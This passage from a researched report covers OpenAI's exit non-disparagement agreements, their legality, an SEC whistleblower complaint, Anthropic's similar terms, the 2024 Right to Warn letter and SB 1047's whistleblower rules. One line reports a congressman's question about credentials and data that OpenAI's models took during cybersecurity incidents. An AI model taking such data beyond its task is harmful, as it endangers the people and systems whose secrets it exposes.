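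In a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement", Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. Altman had told an all-staff meeting that he knew nothing about the clause, and Vox published the documents immediately afterwards, according to Futurism. Markov's declaration is useful evidence of what Altman told the staff, but his conclusion that Altman knew about the clause seems to rest largely on these public documents. The meeting changed Markov's opinion of Altman, and he came to suspect that Altman was also misleading employees about safety. In November 2023 the directors had asked staff to accept that Altman was not candid without giving any examples, but six months later employees could check his statement against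 documents he had signed.

### What OpenAI withdrew and what remained

OpenAI gave up its most unusual terms but kept others that could still discourage former employees from speaking.

| Term | Position after May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses binding only the employee | OpenAI dropped them from its standard exit papers and released former staff |
| Mutual non-disparagement clauses | Still in force |
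| Power to cancel vested units | OpenAI promised not to use it, and in August said it had voided it |
| Power to decide who may sell in a tender offer | OpenAI made no clear public promise to give it up |
| Duty to keep the company's confidential information secret | Still in force |

In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Piper later wrote that this exception covered Sutskever, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. If so, it applied to only a few people, including some of those who knew OpenAI best.

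The wording of the release also varied. Some former employees were told that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" their agreement, which is a statement about the company's present plans. Others were told that it was releasing them from the bans on criticizing the company and recruiting its staff, but not from the rest of the agreement. One former employee, who had since joined METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that the original contract required both sides to sign any change, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. A court might well have held OpenAI to such a public promise, but this was not certain.

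Some former employees did not know whether they were allowed to say that OpenAI had released them from their agreements. One, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that the email releasing him lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so announcing his release would reveal that the agreement had existed. He kept quiet and asked OpenAI for permission, which it gave him.

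Outsiders therefore could not tell why a former employee was silent. She might still be bound by the agreement, be free of it but unsure whether she could say so, or simply not want to discuss it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free to criticise the company say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. This resembles the practice of some companies that publish a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data, and delete it if they receive one, so that readers can infer what happened. The paper expressed particular concern about at least twelve former employees who worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations, because they might be advising a government about OpenAI while under a secret promise not to criticise it.

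A former employee who had been under one of the agreements thought this worry was overstated, because people in such jobs usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan, and some had probably forgotten the clause. That may be true, but nobody outside could check it, and officials who rely on an adviser would want to know about such a promise even if she intended to ignore it.

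Piper was confident that OpenAI had released most people. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the change later told her they had been released, and many others confirmed the same. People who had left before 2019 did not always get an email, but OpenAI released those who asked. The people Piper heard from had chosen to contact a journalist, so they are not a random sample. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from secretly excluding people from a release it had announced to the press, and doing so would have risked another scandal.

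OpenAI's power to exclude former employees from tender offers remained less clear. A spokesperson had told Vox that former employees could historically sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change. That reassured people who had joined a competitor, but not people who had criticised OpenAI. In July five senators asked the company to give up any power to keep critics out of tender offers. In its reply OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported, and repeated that it would not cancel vested equity. It did not respond to the request about tender offers.

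Barring a well-known critic from a sale would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation, so the risk to any one person was probably small. But the sums were large enough for a small risk to matter. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. His remarks show how much a former employee's finances can depend on OpenAI long after it withdrew the clause, though they are not evidence that the company uses the lock-up to silence anyone.

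For some people, the clause had never been the main reason for keeping quiet. The former employee at METR had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before and couldn't recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism, because they cover anything a person learned at the company. She thought the same of the companies' informal power to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there.

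### Were the terms enforceable?

OpenAI withdrew the terms without testing them in court. Departing employees had good arguments against them under contract and labour law, but neither kind of claim would have been a quick or certain remedy for someone with a week to decide whether to sign.

Under contract law, a promise is usually binding only if the person making it gets something in return, called consideration. Something she is already owed doesn't count. OpenAI's agreement listed the employee's vested units as the consideration, but she had already earned them. A lawyer who discussed the case online thought this made the agreement unenforceable. The lawyer also argued that an employee who had agreed to sign a "general release" had agreed to give up legal claims, not to stay silent for life. However, the lawyer was reasoning from general principles, had not seen the contracts, and was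 not licensed in California.

OpenAI could have replied that the units had always been conditional. Employees accepted on joining that they would have to sign a release to keep their equity, so perhaps they had not fully earned it until they signed. This reply would be much stronger if the joining papers defined a release to include a ban on criticism. The company could also have supplied consideration by giving the employee something extra, such as a promise not to criticise her. A court would therefore probably have been most willing to uphold the mutual agreements that OpenAI kept in force.

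Even a strong legal case might not have helped a former employee much. A company that wants to punish a critic usually has to sue her, but OpenAI controlled the equity and the tender offers, so the critic would have had to sue OpenAI and pay lawyers while most of her wealth was out of reach. Companies know that such terms can be useful even if they are legally doubtful. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements in December 2023, said that for employers the cost of a leak is sometimes far greater than the cost of a lawsuit, "so they are willing to take the risk", according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

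The labour-law argument comes from *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 decision of the National Labor Relations Board. An employer had offered severance pay to eleven permanently furloughed workers if they accepted broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board ruled that just offering such terms was illegal, because they would tend to stop people from exercising their right to act together under section 7. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains that the offer is illegal even if the worker never signs the agreement or the employer never enforces it.

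The ruling helps safety critics more than section 7 normally does. A lifelong ban on all criticism also stops a former employee from complaining about pay or harassment, which section 7 clearly protects, so the ban can be illegal even if the person challenging it only wants to talk about AI risk.

But *McLaren Macomb* may not last. A federal appeals court reviewed the case without deciding whether the board's standard was right, so the standard remained binding on the board, according to the law firm Fredrikson. In April 2026 two Republican board members applied it in another case but said they were open to reconsidering it once there was a majority of three, Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reported. The Senate has since confirmed a third Republican, the law firm Benesch noted. On 26 August the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, put severance terms first on a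 list of precedents she still wanted to challenge, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. The first precedent that the new majority reversed, in September, concerned workers' outbursts (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*), so *McLaren Macomb* was still in force at that point.

OpenAI's old terms might be illegal even if the board overrules its current test. Carey's office has asked the board either to adopt a new test or to return to one from 2020. Under the 2020 test, according to Bandini's *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*, an employer could offer such terms only if the employee entered into the agreement voluntarily, there was no coercion, and the terms didn't affect benefits she had already accrued. OpenAI made vested equity depend on a signature, and vested equity looks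 very much like an accrued benefit. The new test, which Carey's office prefers, would favor employers more because it would forbid only explicit waivers of section 7 rights. A general ban on criticism that doesn't mention those rights might be legal under it.

### The complaint to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids companies to hinder people from reporting possible securities violations to it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of breaking this rule. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent a letter about it to the SEC's chair on 1 July. The Washington Post obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and published the story on 13 July.

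The complaint covered more than the exit release, since it also dealt with the agreements that OpenAI's current employees had signed. Kohn's firm listed four alleged violations in a press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
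- Employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these illegal terms.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that the law offers to successful whistleblowers.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present employees about their rights.

These are one side's allegations, and the details of the complaint are confidential. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. But the changes it made in May would not necessarily excuse the earlier contracts. Kohn's letter cited KBR, which the SEC sanctioned in 2015 over a confidentiality agreement even though the company had agreed to correct the wording and contact the employees who had signed it.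 In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million for breaking the same rule.

Kohn said in July that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, every request by an employee since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the outcome of any SEC investigation. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July. Press Herald (2024) reported that, according to the senator's spokesperson, the company had not yet provided the documents they wanted. Also on 1 August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had voided both the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity. Neither the SEC nor the company had announced a result by then.

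A victory at the SEC would have only indirectly helped employees who write open letters, because the rule protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, not those who publish warnings. Newer whistleblower laws have begun to cover reports of danger too.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024 a forum user, citing private information, wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it or tell anyone about the promise. The user knew of no case where Anthropic had threatened vested equity.

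Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had come to think this conflicted with its mission. It had been removing the terms since 1 June, three days before the Right to Warn letter asked AI companies not to use them. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

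The user who had raised the matter objected to that last remark, writing that the agreements had not been unclear, because they plainly forbade the employee to mention the non-disparagement clause. McCandlish replied that he meant anyone who had signed such a confidential agreement could now say so, whatever its terms, and that he was not denying Anthropic had offered them. He added that the company would still honour its own obligations, for instance under mutual agreements.

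Anthropic's practice was less coercive than OpenAI's, because someone who turned down severance pay lost only an offer, whereas departing OpenAI employees risked losing most of what they owned. Another commenter pointed out that confidentiality clauses are common in severance agreements and exist mainly to keep the payment secret. Anthropic's agreements were probably easier to enforce, though, because severance pay is new money and so counts as consideration under contract law. They also resembled the kind of agreement that the labour board had ruled against in *McLaren Macomb*. The secrecy was as harmful as OpenAI's to anyone trying to learn about the company from its former employees, since nobody could tell which of them had accepted money to keep quiet.

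It is not known how many people signed. Several current and former employees wrote that they were under no such agreement, and one who had left in June 2023 said that Anthropic had never offered one. These statements suggest that the company did not ask everyone who left to sign, but they don't show how many did, because people who had signed were not free to say so until McCandlish's reply.

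## June 2024: the Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff speak about risk. By then OpenAI had released most of its former employees from promises never to criticise it. But they still had to keep confidential whatever they had learned at work, including evidence that a model was dangerous or its safeguards weak. The signatories wanted an exception for such evidence.

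The signatories argued that employees had to be able to warn the public because nobody else could do it as well, and they asked companies to commit to four principles. They did not threaten to resign or accuse any company of a particular act.

### How the group formed

After Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, offered Daniel Kokotajlo free legal help. Lessig had earlier advised Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook. Kokotajlo gave Lessig's name to other former employees who contacted him and shared his views, Gazetteer SF reported. About a week after the letter appeared, Lessig was representing fifteen former OpenAI employees. Only seven had signed the letter, so more of them wanted legal advice about speaking out than the list of signatories suggests.

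Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Another signatory, William Saunders, had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. He told Business Insider that the four principles grew out of the exposure of the exit agreements and the dismissal of his former teammate Leopold Aschenbrenner.

Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises a podcast interview in which Aschenbrenner described his dismissal. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from spies. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the directors, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers.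 The company objected to a line in it about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said the document contained nothing confidential, and that OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of giving him another warning.

He had also declined to sign the staff letter of November 2023. He said that before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his team's loyalty and his actions during the board crisis.

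This is his account alone, and OpenAI had not publicly responded to it more than a week later. Because the memo and the company's investigation were both confidential, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI dismissed him partly for taking a security problem to its directors, as he said, or for careless handling of a document, the reason the company gave.

### Testing the argument

The signatories started from the premise that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. That September, for example, Saunders (2024) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI was telling the public that it took security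 seriously, and outsiders could not check this.

Inside information matters less to the question of whether AGI would be dangerous at all. Kokotajlo said on a podcast that people could understand those dangers from public sources, without knowing any of OpenAI's secrets. But outsiders can't work out for themselves whether a particular company is keeping its promises.

Insiders don't always have first-hand knowledge either. Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in a story republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from the companies' joint deployment safety board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of them. A Microsoft spokesman disputed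 this at the time and said the tests had used no OpenAI model. Kokotajlo's information was second-hand, and readers had no records to check it against.

Companies could publish such information voluntarily, but the signatories did not expect all of them to, because AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. OpenAI's nonprofit board was one such structure, and the company's staff and investors had defeated it six months earlier. Helen Toner, a former director, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Verma and Tiku recounted in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers* that the directors therefore could not tell how well the processes worked.

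A company with a motive to avoid oversight isn't necessarily hiding anything, and a disaster would cost it money too. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, called the framework well drafted and thorough, but complained that the public had no good way to tell whether the company followed it. If managers gave the testing team too little time before a launch, only employees would know.

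The signatories also wrote that companies had "only weak obligations" to share information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Members of Congress can request information, but a request does not have the force of a subpoena. More recently, Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not given Congress the information it requested about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He wanted to know, among other things, what had happened to the credentials and data the models took.

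The signatories therefore concluded that, without effective government oversight, employees are "among the few people who can hold" AI companies "accountable to the public". That is roughly right, although employees mostly supply evidence that others must act on. Journalists and directors can also hold a company to account, but they depend on insiders for information. Kelsey Piper could not have exposed the exit agreements without former employees and leaked documents. The signatories did not regard warnings from staff as a substitute for regulation. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that he wanted a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" in charge of AGI.

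Finally, the signatories argued that contracts and fear keep employees quiet. "Broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", they wrote, except to the companies themselves. This is too strong, because employees could discuss AI risk in general, and several had done so for years, but they could not publish the evidence that would make a specific warning convincing. Even after OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity, Hilton wrote, an employee who disclosed such evidence might still fear dismissal and a lawsuit for damages.

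Ziegler told the Associated Press that he had not been afraid to speak up inside OpenAI between 2018 and 2021. Saunders had signed the exit agreement when he left in February 2024. OpenAI had since told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he still thought an interview might cost him equity worth millions of dollars. "I think it's more important to have a public dialogue", he told TIME. Lessig argued that under California law vested equity counts as wages, which an employer can't take back, but he acknowledged that his clients still worried about being sued.

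### What the first three principles would require

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". To comply, it would have to remove these terms from exit, severance and settlement agreements and release everyone who had already agreed to them. OpenAI had done much of this in May but had kept its mutual agreements in force.

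The word "hindering" covers more than cancelling equity, and a company can make equity less useful in other ways. CNBC, which Zvi quotes, reported that in at least two of OpenAI's tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of their holdings, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Using that power only against critics would clearly break the principle. A lower sale limit for all former employees probably would not, even though it makes them more dependent on the company's goodwill.

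The signatories did not define "risk-related" criticism, so a company could call a remark about its chief executive's honesty a personal attack. The first principle also protects only vested equity, so it would not have protected Aschenbrenner's. According to him, OpenAI dismissed him just before his first equity, then worth nearly $1 million, was due to vest, and offered it to him if he signed the exit papers, but he refused.

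The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. With an ordinary hotline, employees rely on a promise that their names won't be revealed. For anonymity to be verifiable, they would need some way to check that the company could not identify them even if it tried. For instance, an outside body could run the system and keep no record linking reports to people. It would still have to confirm that each report came from a current or former employee, or anyone could flood it with false ones.

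No technical system can hide what a report's contents reveal about its author. If only four people have seen a test result, a complaint about it narrows the search to those four. To stay anonymous, an employee might have to wait until more colleagues know about the result, or leave out the details that would make her report useful.

The signatories did not name an independent organisation or say what it could do with a report. Olson (2024), in *AI Whistleblowers Are Stepping Up. It’s About Time*, asked whom these whistleblowers could turn to and pointed to the growing influence of a safety group backed by the British government. A company would have to let its staff share confidential information with the organisation it chose, and that organisation would need people able to judge a technical dispute. Unless the company also promised to answer within a fixed time, it could ignore a report.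 California has since required some AI companies to set up anonymous channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

The third principle is a "culture of open criticism", in which staff may raise concerns about risk with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, so long as "trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". A company would have to let a researcher write publicly that it was moving too fast, and make sure her manager did not hold it against her in promotion decisions. Contracts can do little to prevent this kind of retaliation, because a manager who stops inviting her to meetings may never give a reason, and she would find it hard to prove one.

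The exception for trade secrets could also greatly weaken the principle. Samuel (2024), in *OpenAI insiders are demanding a “right to warn” the public*, stressed that the signatories were not asking to disclose intellectual property. But companies tend to define their secrets broadly. The recipe for training a model is plainly a trade secret. A test showing that users can get around the model's safeguards might be one too, since a competitor could learn from it, yet an employee might want to warn about such a finding. The signatories didn't explain what "appropriately" meant in such a case.

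### Going public with confidential information

The fourth principle was the most contested. It asked companies to promise not to retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists, but said they should otherwise stay free to go to the public.

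This order of steps gives companies a reason to build the channel, because a process that staff trust can make leaks less likely. Saunders and Ziegler both said the principle was meant to produce a procedure that people would use. But the signatories left it unclear who decides whether a procedure has failed.

Suppose an engineer discovers that several hundred colleagues could copy her company's best model without anyone noticing, much as Saunders later described at OpenAI. She reports it through the anonymous channel. The directors reply that they will fix the problem in six months, because fixing it sooner would interrupt training of the next model. The independent organisation agrees with her that six months is too long, but it can't order the company to do anything.

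If she decides whether the process has failed, any employee who loses an argument can declare a failure and publish. If the company decides, it will say the process worked because the directors heard her concern and answered it. The independent organisation would be a better judge than either, as long as the company could not pick a friendly one and the organisation had to decide by a deadline. Without a deadline, the complaint could stay under review until the six months had passed. Legislators could instead protect anyone who reasonably believed the process had failed, and leave a court to decide whether she did. That would be fairer to the company, but she might wait years after losing her job to find out whether the law had protected her.

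Suppose the organisation agrees that she may go public. The signatories wrote that employees should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily", so she has to decide how much to reveal. If she writes only that the company neglects security, she gives away no secrets, but few readers will have reason to believe her. Publishing the flaw would prove her claim but also show thieves how to use it. She could instead reveal how many people can copy the model and how long the directors intend to wait, which may be enough to pressure the company.

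Even that would tell a foreign intelligence service that it needs to bribe only one of several hundred engineers. Until the flaw is fixed, a confidential report to a government agency with the power to act, if one exists, would be safer than any public statement. Saunders avoided most of this difficulty because he spoke seven months after leaving OpenAI, described the weaknesses in the past tense and gave no technical details.

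The choice would be easier if the company had skipped a promised safety test, because the engineer could reveal that without helping anyone misuse the model. How much someone needs to disclose therefore depends on the danger, and no general rule can determine it in advance.

Zvi thought that the first three principles should be uncontroversial but that the fourth went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He argued that in a real emergency an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist her. His approach would discourage careless leaks, but it requires unusual courage. Most people with a warning to give would probably not be prepared, as Kokotajlo was, to give up equity worth about $1.7 million.

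The signatories asked companies to promise voluntarily to follow all four principles, although they had just argued that outsiders can't check whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. These promises would be somewhat easier to check, because an employee punished for speaking would know it and, under the first and third principles, could say so publicly.

### Who signed

| Employer | Status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
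|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Former | 1 | 0 |

The five named people from OpenAI were Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ziegler and Carroll Wainwright. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nobody signed as a current employee of Anthropic or Meta.

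Most of the named signatories had worked on safety. Saunders and Wainwright had researched alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend, and Kumar had studied similar problems at DeepMind. Nanda leads a DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Kokotajlo had forecast AI progress for OpenAI's governance team. These signatories were well placed to judge how their companies handled risk, but less well placed to judge how a disclosure rule would affect the people who build and sell products. AIWI adds that Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, though the letter did not list either of them as working for a competitor in June 2024.

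All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names, and Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Two former employees also withheld theirs, even though OpenAI could no longer dismiss them. Their anonymity is consistent with the letter's claim about fear of retaliation but doesn't prove it, since people also stay anonymous to avoid publicity or awkwardness with friends.

Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic and no particular criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn the public's trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI. Since he wasn't accusing his employer, signing was less risky for him than for someone who was. His signature is good evidence that a DeepMind researcher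 could support the principles openly, but it doesn't show that he could have published a damaging test result.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three well-known computer scientists from outside the companies, endorsed the letter. All had warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Their support made it harder to dismiss the signatories' fears as eccentric, but it was not evidence of what was happening inside OpenAI. Russell told The Drum, a trade magazine, that the letter was "quite brave and effective", particularly because it came from insiders.

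Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in May, did not sign. Leike had already said publicly that safety there had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

### How the companies answered

OpenAI responded politely but made no new commitments. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held said it was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. The company said employees could already raise concerns in office hours with its leaders, in question-and-answer sessions with the board, and through an anonymous integrity hotline, which AIWI dates to April 2024. Held also mentioned the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up in late May.

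These channels met only part of the second principle. Employees could use them to reach managers and directors, but not a regulator or an independent organisation, and they had to trust the company's claim that the hotline was anonymous. Saunders also objected to the new committee because Altman sat on it, telling TIME that Altman felt the need to join every group that might oversee him. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

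Google declined to comment to The New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Verma and Tiku asked for comment on the day of the letter, but one of its researchers, Amanda Askell, said on social media that staff could report breaches of Anthropic's safety policy through an anonymous hotline.

### The case against the letter

The most detailed criticism came from Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, who supported whistleblower protections in some form but called the letter a serious error. He argued that AI companies had long tolerated, and even supported, employees who talked publicly about catastrophe, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He thought the fourth principle would end this arrangement by giving safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". Product teams would then stop inviting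 safety researchers to sensitive meetings, he predicted, and the researchers would lose the chance to fix problems early.

Askell replied that colleagues at Anthropic asked for her view on launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers part of Achiam's worry by showing that teams can work with someone who may object to a launch, but objecting in a meeting is different from telling the public afterwards. TIME pointed out that Achiam's argument also depends partly on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly, which recent events had called into question. If Aschenbrenner's account is true, the company itself had damaged that trust by punishing an employee who took his concerns no further than the board.

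Achiam's description of the letter was also too broad. The signatories wanted employees to use an adequate internal process first and to reveal no more than necessary. But OpenAI had no process that met their standard, so an employee there could have gone public at once, which was closer to "carte blanche". Achiam would have preferred a policy that protected discussion of risk without any confidential material. That would preserve trust, but it would not help an engineer who knows that hundreds of people can copy a model. The disagreement is over whether such cases are common and serious enough to justify the leaks that protecting these disclosures would bring.

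Achiam also warned that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", even if the employee meant well. The third principle excludes trade secrets, but under the fourth, employees need only show restraint. The letter would have been clearer if it had listed what employees must never publish, such as model weights, methods for making weapons and unpatched security flaws. The signatories could have accepted such a list without giving up much, since employees rarely need those details to give a warning.

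Other critics complained that the letter contained too little about what was wrong. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the accompanying New York Times story contained only one specific complaint, the disputed one about Bing, and that the signatories had little to say about what safe development would look like. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was harsher in *The Open Letter*. He had expected an account of bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found people worrying about "a piece of paper they signed". He thought they should speak out and accept the consequences.

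Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. The agreements explain only some of it, since Nanda said he had nothing to report and the signatories could have described safe development without revealing any secrets. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* suggested another explanation: the employees who left OpenAI feared that its way of working would miss future dangers, rather than having seen a secret and dangerous breakthrough. Employees with that sort of worry would have no single dramatic revelation to make.

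A request for safe ways to report problems can be justified before any scandal occurs. Lessig compared the right to warn to fire alarms in schools, which are installed before there is a fire. The comparison supports the second principle well but the fourth less well, because a false alarm only empties a building for a few minutes, while a company can't take back confidential information once it is public. One clear example of a danger that internal channels had failed to fix would have greatly strengthened the signatories' case for the fourth principle. Saunders's testimony about model theft three months later came closest, though he did not say whether anyone had reported the weaknesses internally.

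Hammond's advice to speak out anyway was less fair to people who, like Kokotajlo, had already taken risks. The public will also miss most warnings if only people willing to lose everything can give them.

Several signatories, including Ziegler, had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority. Critics accuse the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. Ziegler answered that the group also cared about fairness, misuse, job losses and manipulation. Those ties might explain why these signatories worried about AI more than their colleagues did, but they have little bearing on whether a company should be able to punish someone for reporting a broken commitment.

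Only four current OpenAI employees signed the letter, whereas nearly all of the company's staff had signed the one in November 2023. Fear and the exit agreements may have kept some people from signing, but many employees probably agreed with Achiam or were content, and the number of signatures isn't enough to tell how many. The low count matters less because the signatories didn't claim to speak for the staff. They wanted protection for people who disagree with their employer, who will often be a minority.

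The small number of signatories limited the pressure they could put on the companies. Only five of the thirteen were current employees, so even if all five had resigned together, OpenAI would have lost four people and Google DeepMind one.

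## 2024 and 2025: letters to governments on SB 1047 and OpenAI's restructuring

The Right to Warn signatories had asked AI companies for voluntary promises, but over the next year several signatories turned to officials who could force a company to act. In August and September 2024, current and former employees asked California to enact SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge and two state attorneys general to keep the company under its nonprofit's control. The judge refused to consider their brief, but in May OpenAI gave up its plan to end that control.

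### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to apply to the few companies able to train the largest models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these at a cost of more than $10 million.

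Before training began, the bill required the developer to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. It also required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

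SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

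If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop the violation.

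The whistleblower clause mattered most to employees. Developers could not stop employees from giving information to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This protection applied if an employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The clause therefore covered reports of dangerous but legal conduct, which California's main whistleblower statute leaves out. It also covered models below the $100 million threshold and protected contractors, as well as unpaid advisers who assessed risk.

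The bill also required developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who used it a monthly update, and pass each report to directors and officers it did not implicate. This came close to the second Right to Warn principle. The bill did not protect employees who went to the press. It let the attorney general or labor commissioner decide whether to publish a complaint, a decision the Right to Warn signatories had left open. The official could publish if that served the public interest, after removing confidential or dangerous details.

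Earlier disclosures by OpenAI's former staff probably helped shape this clause. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told The Markup (2024) that she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Large technology companies fought the rest of the bill but said little against this clause.

### Former employees answer OpenAI

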